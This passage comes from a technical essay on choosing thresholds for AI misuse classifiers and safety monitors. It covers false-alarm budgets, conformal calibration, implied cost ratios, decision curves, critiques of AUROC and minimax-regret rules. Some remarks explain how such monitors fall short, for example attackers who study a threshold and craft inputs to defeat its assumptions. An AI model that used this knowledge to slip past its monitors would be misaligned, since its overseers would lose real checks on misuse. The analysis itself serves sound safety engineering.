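The third step looks impossible without knowing how harmless scores are distributed, but the distribution drops out. Imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly a share α of all harmless items would exceed. The kth score breaks the budget only if it lies below this ideal threshold, which means that at least k of the n examples scored below it. Each example does so with probability 1 − α, so the calculation is the same as for coin tosses with a biased coin:

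probability of breaking the budget = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Statisticians call the sorted scores order statistics. If several examples share a score, the true probability may be lower than the formula gives, which makes the formula conservative.

The safest threshold in the list is the highest score, since the classifier then flags only items that score above every harmless example. Even then, the false alarm rate exceeds the limit α with probability (1 − α)^n, where n is the number of harmless examples. A developer who wants 95% confidence of staying within the limit needs enough examples to bring this probability down to 5% or less. That takes 59 examples for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit, and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

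The minimum sample is a poor choice if more data are available, since the algorithm has to leave a wide margin for bad luck. These are the typical results in the numerical example for a budget of 0.1% held with 95% confidence:

| Harmless examples | Examples that may score above the threshold | Threshold | True false-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 3.50 | 0.02% | 31 |
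| 10,000 | 4 | 3.31 | 0.05% | 38 |
| 100,000 | 83 | 3.14 | 0.08% | 44 |
| No limit | 0.1% of them | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46 |

Using 100,000 examples instead of 2,995 catches 13 more harmful requests a day with the same classifier. 100,000 requests are 1% of one day's traffic, and reviewers would hardly need to label them, because at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 a random sample of that size contains about one harmful request. The examples have to be independent, however, because a thousand prompts from one user's script provide much less information than a thousand from different people.

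### Limiting misses takes the right attacks

The same formula applies to misses. To keep the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 299 harmful examples and must set the threshold no higher than the lowest score among them. In the numerical example, that threshold would typically be about 0.17, which flags 43% of harmless requests.

Finding 299 real examples requires searching about 30 million requests, or three days of traffic, and recognising every harmful one. Red teams (people whom a developer pays to attack its systems) can write 299 attacks much faster. But the guarantee then covers real attacks only if they resemble the red team's, and the developer has no way to sample real attacks in advance.

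Medical researchers have a milder version of this problem. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients of the rarer type, about half of the 59 that a 5% limit requires. They remove this minimum by assuming that the measurements follow bell curves. On a breast cancer dataset too small for the umbrella algorithm at a 5% limit, their method kept to the limit but made the other kind of error 66% of the time. A guardrail's developer could make a similar assumption about attack scores, but attackers can craft inputs that violate it.

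Wrong labels do more damage to a limit on misses than to one on false alarms. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real databases are incorrect. They showed that the ordinary umbrella algorithm still keeps to its limit when some labels are wrong, but sets such a cautious threshold that the other error rate rises steeply. If 15 of the 299 harmful examples in the numerical example were really harmless, the lowest score among the 299 would typically be about −1.7, and the guardrail would flag 95% of harmless traffic. By contrast, if one in a thousand of the supposedly harmless examples were really an attack, a guardrail with a 0.1% limit on false alarms would catch about 40 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 46.

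Yao and colleagues' correction requires someone to supply a lower bound on the amount of mislabelling. Zhang and colleagues estimate the amount from the data, but they must assume a particular mathematical relation between the classes.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction is another way to keep the false alarm rate within a limit, α. For each new item, Bista and colleagues count the harmless calibration examples that score at least as high, add 1, and divide by n + 1, where n is the total number of harmless calibration examples. They flag the item if the result is no more than α.

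This guarantee is weaker than the umbrella algorithm's. The false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, but it may exceed the limit for the sample the developer actually has. A 0.1% limit needs 999 examples rather than 2,995, but with 999 there is about a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.1%. In tests with 100 calibration emails and a 1% limit, Bista and colleagues measured an average rate of 0.6%, with a standard deviation just as large. They recommend at least 1,000 examples.

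Their main experiment set a 1% limit on false alarms for three phishing filters. With a threshold chosen on ordinary validation data, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. Chance is unlikely to explain the overshoot, since the validation data included 1,705 legitimate emails. A likelier cause is that Claude gave only 11 distinct scores, so a threshold meant to flag the top 1% may flag a large group of emails tied at that score. The conformal threshold lowered the rate to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of malicious emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%.

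GPT-4o did worse. It gave ten distinct scores, and the only conformal threshold within the limit used a tenth of the allowed false alarms and caught 56.4% of malicious emails, down from 88.7%. Flagging a random fraction of the tied emails, in line with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, raised this to 80.0%. But 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random draw, which is hard to explain to someone whose email was blocked. Averaging three runs of the model gave finer scores and caught 73.2% of malicious emails without random decisions at the threshold.

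Conformal risk control, a later extension, can limit quantities other than a simple error rate. The developer defines a loss for each item, such as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, that can only grow as the threshold moves in one direction. The method picks the most permissive threshold for which

(n × average loss on the calibration examples + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The expected loss on the next item is then within the limit, provided that the calibration examples and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from a single unchanging source meet this condition, but attacks by someone who has studied the threshold aren't exchangeable with attacks from before it existed.

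*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the method to tool calls, the instructions that an AI agent sends to other software. Each kind of field in a call gets its own threshold and its own limit on violations let through. The loss is the share of all fields, including harmless ones, that are both corrupted and allowed. The rarer attacks are in the calibration data, the easier the limit is to meet. At an attack prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a system that flagged nothing would easily meet a limit of 0.1%. Limiting the share of attacks missed requires calibrating on attacks alone.

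Harmless traffic also changes. Bista and colleagues give a bound that adds the size of the shift (measured as a difference in probability) to the limit, so a shift of 0.1 percentage points can double a rate held at 0.1% but matters little when the limit is 10%. A change in the source of prompts can change the false alarm rate much more than sampling error does. The monitors in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) flagged 1% of one pool of 10,000 harmless prompts and 2.0% to 3.6% of another.

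No calibration method improves the classifier. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical frameworks and found that a single calibrated threshold was simple and effective, but its performance was limited by the quality of the signal it used.

### Where the number comes from

When people review a monitor's flags, the limit on false alarms can be based on how many flags they can review. If 100 reviewers can each handle 100 flags a day, the service in the numerical example can allow 10,000 false alarms among its ten million requests, or 0.1%. Exceeding the limit gives reviewers more work. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, where a false-alarm rate of 1.5% instead of 1% means about 750 needless reviews a day instead of 500.

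A stricter threshold can leave reviewers with much less to read. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The team ran a language model four times over each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and flagged any conversation in which at least one run found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. After they removed the cases Ash's own classifier had already caught, 276 were left for clinicians to read, and the clinicians confirmed 45. For 10,000 conversations from December, the team required three of the four runs to agree. That left 68 to read, and the clinicians confirmed 35.

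The stricter rule would have dropped the 318 September conversations that only one or two runs flagged. The audit confirmed none of these as cases where Ash wrongly failed to offer crisis resources, which is some reassurance about what the rule would miss. Most monitors have no such check, because nobody reads what falls below the threshold.

Exceeding reviewers' capacity may waste their time and also let more dangerous actions through. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. Turan is clear that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and was not measured on people. Still, any reviewer who tires badly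 enough will produce the same pattern, and a budget based on capacity guards against it.

A guardrail that refuses requests automatically needs no reviewers, so its limit on false alarms has to reflect how many refusals users will tolerate. Complaints and cancelled subscriptions give developers some evidence of this, but a user who quietly leaves after a refusal is hard to distinguish from one who had finished.

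Many budgets are conventions. Neyman and Pearson illustrated their idea with a rule that rejects a true hypothesis "not more, say, than once in a hundred times". The umbrella algorithm's default is 5%, and researchers who test AI monitors often use 1% or 0.1%. A shared convention makes classifiers easier to compare, but it is not a reason to run a service at that rate.

Tong and colleagues suggest looking at the curve before fixing the limit. In their data, from a project that forecasts state-led mass killings, only 60 of 6,365 records preceded a killing. For their best classifier, they judged that limiting missed killings to 20% was reasonable if political scientists wanted to keep false alarms at or below 40%. This is sensible, but choosing a limit this way means weighing one error against the other, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

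### The cost ratio behind a budget

Any budget can be turned back into a cost ratio. The threshold it produces has some likelihood ratio c, and that threshold is also the cheapest one when:

cost ratio = (1 − p) / (p × c)

With a budget of 0.1%, c is about 118 in the numerical example. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the developer is therefore acting as if one miss were as bad as about 850 false alarms. Other budgets and prevalences give:

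| Budget | Share of harmful requests caught | Cost ratio at 1 in 10,000 | Cost ratio at 1 in 100,000 | Cost ratio at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 840 | 8,400 | 84,000 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 85 | 850 | 8,500 |
| 0.01% | 24% | 13 | 130 | 1,300 |

The main objection to budgets is that they hide this judgement. A developer who announces a limit of 0.1% sounds cautious and neutral, and never has to defend the implied cost ratio of 850. That ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to harm. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the budget has to fall to 0.05% and the ratio drops to about 465. If engineers retrain the classifier so that harmful requests score 4 on average, the same 0.1% budget implies a ratio of about 1,280. If spam and bioweapons requests are equally common and equally easy to detect, a company that applies one budget to both treats a miss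 as equally serious in either case.

Defenders of a limit on false alarms can argue that it is easy to audit. An outsider with access to the classifier and 100,000 harmless prompts can check in an afternoon whether the false-alarm rate on those prompts is below 0.1%, whereas no experiment could check a claim that a miss is 850 times as bad as a false alarm. Setting a limit also doesn't require estimating prevalence or harm, which is the quantity developers know least about. Tong, Xia and colleagues prefer a limit when people can't agree on costs, or when weighing costs against benefits would be morally unacceptable, as in their view it is in medical diagnosis.

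The argument from auditing is good, but an audit of false alarms doesn't measure how many attacks are missed. A classifier that flagged 0.1% of requests at random would pass the audit and stop almost no attacks. The moral argument is weaker, because the cost ratio implied by the limit affects users and victims in the same way whether or not anyone has calculated it. Other ways to avoid assigning costs give different results. Feng and colleagues also call it "difficult or immoral" to assign costs in some cases, and they mention the convention of setting the cost ratio equal to the number of harmless items per harmful one. In the numerical example that ratio is about 100,000, which gives 668,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

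A developer can keep the advantages of a budget and disclose most of what a budget alone would leave hidden by publishing the implied cost ratio beside it, for several plausible prevalences. In the numerical example, a budget of 0.1% implies a ratio of 850. This is below 1,000, the lowest ratio anyone in the example considers plausible, so the budget is too strict for every plausible ratio. Budgets consistent with the plausible range run from about 0.12% to about 23%.

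## Using a range of costs instead of one number

People who can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree that some ratios are absurd. Hardly anyone would refuse a billion harmless requests to stop one ordinary phishing email, or let a bioweapons request through to spare ten students a refusal. Judgements like these limit the ratio to a range, which is enough to reject some thresholds. With further assumptions, people can use the range to choose a single threshold.

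### From bounds on costs to bounds on thresholds

The best threshold falls as the cost ratio rises, so the lowest plausible ratio sets the upper limit on the threshold and the highest sets the lower limit. In the numerical example, the ratio is between 1,000 and 1,000,000, so the threshold should be between 0.73 and 3.04.

A developer can reject any threshold below 0.73 or above 3.04 without knowing the true ratio. For example, a false-alarm budget of 0.01% produces a threshold of 3.72. Lowering it to 3.04 catches 25 more harmful requests a day and adds about 11,000 false alarms, or about 440 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile at a ratio of 1,000 and even more so at any higher ratio. The same reasoning rules out thresholds below 0.73. A budget of 0.1%, which implies a ratio of 850, produces a threshold of 3.09. This is only slightly too strict, since at a ratio of 1,000 its cost is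 about 0.3% higher than that of 3.04.

Every threshold inside the bounds is the best one for some plausible cost ratio, so the bounds can't eliminate any more thresholds. Uncertainty about prevalence widens the bounds. If the prevalence could be ten times higher or lower than 1 in 100,000, the remaining thresholds run from about 0 to 3.8, with false-alarm rates from 0.007% to 51%.

A better classifier makes the disagreement matter less. If engineers retrain it so that harmful requests score 4 on average, the same thousandfold range of ratios gives false-alarm rates from 0.08% to 7.7%, instead of from 0.12% to 23%. The person most worried about attacks and the person most worried about refusals would still choose very different thresholds, but each would find the other's choice easier to accept.

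### Decision curve analysis

Doctors have a similar problem, because patients differ in how much they fear a disease and how much they fear the treatment. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to judge a diagnostic model over a whole range of such preferences, using only the data on which the model was tested. They calculate a quantity called net benefit for each preference. In the notation used earlier, with p for prevalence, d for the share of harmful items caught, f for the false-alarm rate and R for the cost ratio:

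net benefit = p × d − (1 − p) × f / R

Net benefit is the number of harmful items caught minus 1/R for each false alarm, where R is the number of false alarms that would offset one catch. The medical papers write 1/R as the odds at a "threshold probability", the lowest probability of disease at which someone would choose to intervene. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer accepts nine that don't find one, so the threshold probability is 10% and R is 9.

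*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical group of men, 10% of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. A test finds 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. At a cost ratio of 9, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, which is equivalent to finding three cancers in every 100 men with no needless biopsies. Doing no biopsies has a net benefit of 0, and so does biopsying everyone at this ratio. For patients worried enough about cancer to have a ratio above about 13.5, biopsying everyone is better than relying on the test.

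A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with one line for each model and one for each of two baselines, intervening on everyone and on nobody. If one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences, Vickers and colleagues recommend it whatever the individual patient prefers. If the lines cross within that range, they would call the model's benefit unproven, or limited to people with particular preferences.

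Both baselines are real options for a guardrail. Anthropic came close to flagging everything when it blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch, and a service that runs without classifiers flags nothing. Multiplying net benefit by ten million gives these daily figures for the numerical example, in harmful requests caught after the deduction for false alarms:

| Cost ratio | Flag nothing | Flag everything | Classifier, threshold reset for each ratio | Classifier, threshold fixed at 3.09 | Classifier, threshold fixed at 1.50 |
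|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | −9,900 | 37 | 36 | −575 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −900 | 65 | 45 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 46 | 87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 90 | 97 | 46 | 93 |

The classifier beats both baselines at every ratio in the range if its threshold is reset for each one. At the highest ratio, it beats flagging everything by fewer than seven requests, but each of those requests counts as much as a million false alarms.

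This result is weaker than it looks, because a well-calibrated classifier with a freely adjustable threshold can match either baseline and so can never do worse. The comparison is more useful for exposing bad calibration, which the area under the ROC curve can't detect. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate model that did worse than biopsying everyone because it underestimated the risk. If the classifier in the example overestimated the odds of harm tenfold, a developer with a cost ratio of 1,000 would set the threshold at 2.27 instead of 3.04, and the net benefit would be about −40, so the service would be better off without the classifier.

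The curve also can't be used to choose the threshold. Vickers and colleagues call the idea that it can a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". Investigators should first decide which threshold probabilities are reasonable, and then check whether the model helps across them. A doctor can apply a different threshold to each patient, but a guardrail usually has one for everybody. In the example, no single threshold beats both baselines across the whole range of plausible ratios. The threshold has to be above about 2.45 to beat flagging nothing at a ratio of 1,000, but below about 1.69 to beat flagging everything at a ratio of 1,000,000.

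### Averaging over the range

A developer willing to assign a probability to each cost ratio in the range can average over them. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, a fixed threshold with F false alarms and M misses a day has a total daily cost of F + R × M, in units of one false alarm. Because F and M don't depend on R, the average cost is F + (mean of R) × M. The best fixed threshold is therefore the one that would be best if R were known to equal its mean.

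The mean depends heavily on the distribution. A log-uniform distribution makes each tenfold band equally likely, so the ratio is as likely to be between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100,000 and 1,000,000. Its mean over the shared range is (1,000,000 − 1,000) / ln(1,000), or about 145,000, and the corresponding threshold flags about 8% of harmless traffic. A uniform distribution has a mean of about 500,000, and its threshold flags about 17%. The uniform distribution puts 90% of the probability on ratios above 100,000, so the log-uniform distribution better describes someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude.

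Even with the log-uniform distribution, 90% of the mean comes from ratios above 100,000, so the upper bound matters much more than the lower one. Reducing the lower bound from 1,000 to 100 lowers the false-alarm rate from 8.4% to 7.0%, while raising the upper bound from 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 increases it to 24%.

The threshold also depends on which of the two costs is uncertain. In the case just described, a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs between $1,000 and $1,000,000. If instead a miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs between 10 cents and $100, the ratio has the same range. But with a log-uniform distribution, the average false alarm costs about $14.50, so a miss costs only about 6,900 times as much as the average false alarm. In general, the threshold depends on the average cost of a miss divided by the average cost of a false alarm, which can be very different from the average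 ratio.

| Uncertain cost | Distribution | Cost ratio that matters | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Uniform | 500,000 | 0.96 | 17% | 2 |
| Miss | Log-uniform | 145,000 | 1.38 | 8.4% | 5 |
| False alarm | Log-uniform | 6,900 | 2.39 | 0.84% | 27 |
| False alarm | Uniform | 2,000 | 2.80 | 0.25% | 42 |

All four rows use the same range of cost ratios, 1,000 to 1,000,000, but their false-alarm rates differ by a factor of almost 70. For AI misuse, the harm from a miss is much less certain than the harm from a refusal, so the first two rows fit better. Averaging then gives a lower threshold than the midpoint of the range, which is about 32,000 on a logarithmic scale. A threshold based on that midpoint would flag only 3% of harmless traffic.

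### When the average has no finite value

The upper bound has kept the mean finite so far, but without a bound the mean may not exist. Suppose the chance that the cost ratio exceeds x is the square root of 1,000 / x, for any x above 1,000. The median ratio is then 4,000, and the ratio has only about a 3% chance of exceeding 1,000,000. A threshold based on the median would flag 0.5% of harmless traffic.

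But the tail of this distribution is so heavy that the average is infinite. Very high ratios become less likely more slowly than they become more costly, so each further band of ratios adds more to the average than the last. Capping the ratio, by treating anything above some limit as equal to the limit, gives these results:

| Cap on the cost ratio | Average ratio | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
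| 1 million | 62,000 | 4.9% |
| 100 million | 630,000 | 19% |
| 10 billion | 6.3 million | 45% |
| 1 trillion | 63 million | 74% |

Without a cap on the cost of a missed attack, every threshold that misses any attacks has an infinite expected cost. The only way to avoid this is to flag everything, which would shut down the service if the classifier blocks what it flags. The same would be true of a far better classifier if it still missed an occasional attack.

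A developer can reasonably argue that no request can do unlimited harm, and impose a cap. The cap then largely determines the threshold, even though it depends on the part of the distribution people know least about. An average is therefore a sensible guide when people can defend the cap. Otherwise, the resulting false-alarm rate mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of cap.

### Hand's objection to the area under the curve

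Averaging can also help a developer choose between classifiers before anyone has set a threshold. A company that supplies a moderation model to many customers needs to compare classifiers this way, because each customer will choose a threshold to suit its own costs. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Hand (2009) showed in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUROC contains hidden assumptions about costs, and that these assumptions differ between classifiers.

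Each cost ratio R corresponds to a value c, the cost of a false alarm as a share of the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss, so c = 1 / (1 + R). For each c, there is a threshold that minimises the cost of errors. Averaging these minimum costs over different values of c gives an overall measure of the classifier, which depends on how much weight each c receives. Hand proved that if the weights follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores, converted to probabilities, the average cost is 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC). Ranking classifiers by AUROC is therefore the same as ranking them by average cost, with different weights for each classifier.

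In the numerical example, the AUROC puts about 23% of its weight on the plausible range of cost ratios, 1,000 to 1,000,000, and nearly all the rest on higher ratios. After engineers retrain the classifier so that harmful requests score 4 on average, the share on the plausible range falls below 8%, even though the harm from a missed attack hasn't changed. Hand compares this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person being measured.

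Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, the weights follow a beta distribution with both parameters set to 2, which gives the most weight to cases where the two kinds of error cost roughly the same. The H-measure and AUROC can rank classifiers differently. Hand built two simple models to predict whether bank customers would turn out good or bad. The model with the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) had the lower H-measure (0.035 against 0.038), although both models performed poorly.

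This default is poorly suited to rare harms, because it puts only about three millionths of its weight on cost ratios of 1,000 or more. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) revised it after hearing from researchers with very unbalanced data, including one whose rarer class made up only 0.032% of cases. The new default peaks where c equals the prevalence, which corresponds to a cost ratio of about 100,000 in the numerical example. But the peak is so broad that ratios of 1,000 or more get only about 0.2% of the weight, and the average c is about a third, which corresponds to a miss being twice as bad as a false alarm. Raising a parameter called k from its default of 3 narrows the curve, but k would have to be around 100,000 to concentrate the weight near the peak.

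The position of the peak is questionable too. In 2009, Hand called it "almost certainly inappropriate" to set costs from class sizes for convenience. Hand and Anagnostopoulos do advise researchers to use their own knowledge of costs whenever they can, and offer the default for those who won't.

### Replies to Hand

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied that Hand's result depends on people always choosing the best threshold for their costs. They thought this assumption too optimistic, since users may know nothing about ROC curves and the best threshold on test data may not be the best in use. If someone instead uses the score of a random item from the data as the threshold, and every value of c is equally likely, the average loss is still a linear function of the AUROC, and the weights on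 costs no longer depend on the classifier.

This makes the AUROC coherent, but only for a user who picks thresholds almost blindly. In the numerical example, a random item is almost certainly harmless, so half of the thresholds chosen this way would flag more than half of harmless traffic. A developer with even a rough idea of costs would choose better thresholds.

They also make a point that is more useful for safety classifiers. They prefer to average over "skew", which combines costs with prevalence, and they show that the H-measure is a variation on the area under the cost curve, an older kind of graph. A cost curve plots the lowest achievable cost at each skew. Each threshold is a straight line on the graph, and the curve follows whichever line is lowest. For false alarms in the numerical example, skew is (1 − p) / (1 − p + p × R). The plausible cost ratios occupy only the first thousandth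 of Hand's scale for c but run from 0.09 to 0.99 on the skew scale. A developer can therefore read the relevant part of a cost curve easily, even when attacks are very rare.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) later argued, in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…*, that the problem doesn't depend on costs. The AUROC also amounts to averaging the share of correct classifications over probability thresholds, again with weights that depend on the classifier. But they accepted an exception for cases where a team will review a fixed share of items. The threshold then has to depend on the classifier's scores, and the AUROC becomes a coherent average over possible shares.

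Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, reached a compatible conclusion by matching common measures to different ways of choosing a threshold. The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about which user the measure should describe. A team that reviews AI monitor flags fits the exception, but the AUROC treats every share of items flagged, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. A team that can read 10,000 flags from ten million items will never review 40% of the items.

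### Scores for a bounded range

If the plausible costs lie within a range, it makes sense to average the cost of errors over only that range. The ordinary Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, averages this cost over every threshold probability from 0 to 1, so it gives weight to cost ratios that nobody would defend. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Brier score to provide a quick way of averaging over only the plausible range.

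Their bounded version takes a lowest and a highest plausible threshold probability, a and b. It replaces any prediction below a with a and any prediction above b with b, a step called clipping. With q for the prediction and y for the outcome (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), the score is:

bounded score = [average of (y − clip(q))² − average of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

A lower result is better. It is proportional to the average cost of errors over the range, assuming users act on the predictions as probabilities. Clipping works because a prediction below a or above b leads to the same decision at every plausible cost ratio, so its exact value doesn't matter. A logarithmic version spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, which suits a range as wide as the one in the numerical example.

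Restricting the range of costs can reverse a ranking. Flores and colleagues repeated an earlier simulation in which 20% of patients had a disease. A highly sensitive test had an ordinary Brier score of 0.41, far worse than the 0.20 for assuming that nobody was ill. Over threshold probabilities from 5% to 20%, the test did better, scoring 0.12 against 0.35 for assuming that nobody was ill.

They also compared four models of breast cancer risk, where guidelines disagree about whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best bounded score between 1.66% and 3%. Those guidelines imply cost ratios from about 32 to 59, which is less than a twofold range. The ranking of models can change more easily within a thousandfold range, so a developer should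 look at the whole curve as well as the average.

Researchers seldom use measures that allow for uncertain costs. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, examine 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at the machine-learning conference ICML and 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At CHIL, a conference on health, 78.8% reported the AUROC. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or similar measures. The team checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the preference for accuracy and AUROC is too large to be explained by labelling errors.

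In the bounded scores, Flores and colleagues hold the cost of a miss fixed and let the cost of intervening vary. That suits prostate cancer screening, where patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about side effects. It is a limitation for a safety classifier for AI misuse, because the harm from a miss is the main unknown. A developer can correct for this by multiplying the cost at each cost ratio by that ratio before averaging. In the numerical example, with a log-uniform distribution, this puts 90% of the weight on cost ratios above 100,000, so the choice of classifier depends mostly on how few attacks each one misses at low thresholds.

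## Choosing by the worst case or by regret

Averaging over cost ratios requires a probability for each ratio, and a developer may have no good basis for assigning one. Statisticians and economists have proposed rules that require no probabilities, only a list of the possibilities and the cost of each choice under each one. In the numerical example, the possibilities are all the cost ratios from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

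### Ellsberg's urns

Savage, a statistician, argued that rational people don't need such rules. He proved that anyone whose choices obey certain plausible axioms acts as if they had assigned a probability to every possibility. Ellsberg (1961) replied with thought experiments in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In one of them, an urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone who bets on a colour and draws it wins $100. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn whose contents they know.

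No probabilities fit these choices. Preferring the known urn whether the bet is on red or black implies that each color has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Many people, including Savage, kept to their choices after Ellsberg explained the conflict with the axioms.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people also care about ambiguity, which is high when the evidence behind a probability is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. The harm from a missed attack is highly ambiguous in this sense, because there are few past cases and experts disagree about them.

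### The rules

As in averaging, the daily cost of a threshold t is L(t, R) = F + R × M, where F is the number of false alarms a day, M is the number of misses a day, and R is the cost ratio. Best(R) is the lowest cost that any threshold achieves at ratio R.

Wald's minimax rule chooses the threshold with the lowest cost in the worst case:

minimise, over t, the maximum over R of L(t, R)

According to Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Wald thought it reasonable to choose the option with the smallest worst-case cost when nobody knows the probabilities. Economists usually count benefits instead of costs and call the same rule maximin.

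Savage proposed minimax regret, although he preferred probabilities where people had them. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the true costs:

minimise, over t, the maximum over R of [L(t, R) − Best(R)]

A variant, relative regret, divides by the best cost instead of subtracting it, so it limits how many times worse than the best choice the result can be:

minimise, over t, the maximum over R of [L(t, R) / Best(R)]

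Hurwicz, an economist, suggested in 1951 that people needn't look only at the worst case. His rule gives the best case a weight α between 0 and 1, and the worst case the rest:

minimise, over t, α × (minimum over R of L(t, R)) + (1 − α) × (maximum over R of L(t, R))

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule for people who have some idea of the probabilities but can't settle on one set. They start with a collection C of probability distributions and judge each option by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in C. For a threshold, the rule is:

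minimise, over t, the maximum over P in C of the average of L(t, R) under P

The rule is ordinary averaging if C contains a single distribution, and Wald's minimax if C contains every distribution over the range. It explains the usual choices about the urns, because someone who follows it judges a bet on red by an urn with few red balls and a bet on black by an urn with few black ones.

One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms is that hedging between two equally good options is at least as good as choosing either one. For example, someone who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn should be at least as happy to let a coin choose the colour, since that gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

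### Results in the numerical example

| Rule | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Misses a day | Largest regret, in false alarms a day | Largest multiple of the best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2 | 2.3 million | 37 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 0.96 | 17% | 2.1 | 1.6 million | 26 |
| Minimax regret | 1.18 | 12% | 3.4 | 1.1 million | 19 |
| Relative regret | 1.95 | 2.6% | 15 | 11.4 million | 4.3 |

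If the cost ratio is between 1,000 and 1,000,000, minimax loss gives the same threshold as a known ratio of 1,000,000. A higher ratio increases the loss at every threshold, so the worst case is always the top of the range, and the bottom doesn't affect the choice. A developer who learned that the ratio was at least 500,000 would keep the same threshold.

Minimax regret takes both ends into account. At a ratio of 1,000, a low threshold causes regret because it flags too much. At a ratio of 1,000,000, a high threshold causes regret because it misses too much. The rule picks the threshold at which these two regrets are equal. The best achievable cost is about 63,400 at the lower ratio and 3,487,000 at the higher one, so:

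F + 1,000 × M − 63,400 = F + 1,000,000 × M − 3,487,000

The false-alarm terms cancel, leaving M = 3,423,600 / 999,000, or about 3.4 misses a day. The threshold that produces this many misses flags about 12% of harmless traffic. It would also be the best threshold if the cost ratio were known to be about 262,000.

Relative regret gives a much higher threshold, the best one for a cost ratio of about 26,000. Its cost is about 4.3 times the lowest achievable at either end of the range, and a smaller multiple in between. That multiple still means a large loss when the lowest achievable cost is high. If the true ratio is 1,000,000, this threshold's cost exceeds that of the best one by the equivalent of 11.4 million false alarms a day.

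It is enough to check regret at the two ends of the range of cost ratios. For a fixed threshold, the cost plotted against the cost ratio is a straight line. Best(R) follows the lowest of these lines at each ratio, so it never gets steeper as the ratio rises. A threshold's regret is its own line minus Best(R), which makes regret a convex curve that is highest at one end of the range. The ends are also enough for relative regret, because the ratios at which a threshold costs no more than, say, five times the best form an unbroken interval. If both ends of the range are in that interval, so is everything between them.

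Choosing a weight in Hurwicz's rule is equivalent to choosing a cost ratio. For any threshold, the best case is a ratio of 1,000 and the worst is 1,000,000, so if α is the weight on the best case, the weighted cost is the cost at a ratio of α × 1,000 + (1 − α) × 1,000,000. Equal weights give a ratio of about 500,000. Putting 99% of the weight on the best case lowers the ratio to about 11,000, and the service then flags 1.3% of harmless traffic. A weight of 99% may be no easier to defend than a ratio of 11,000.

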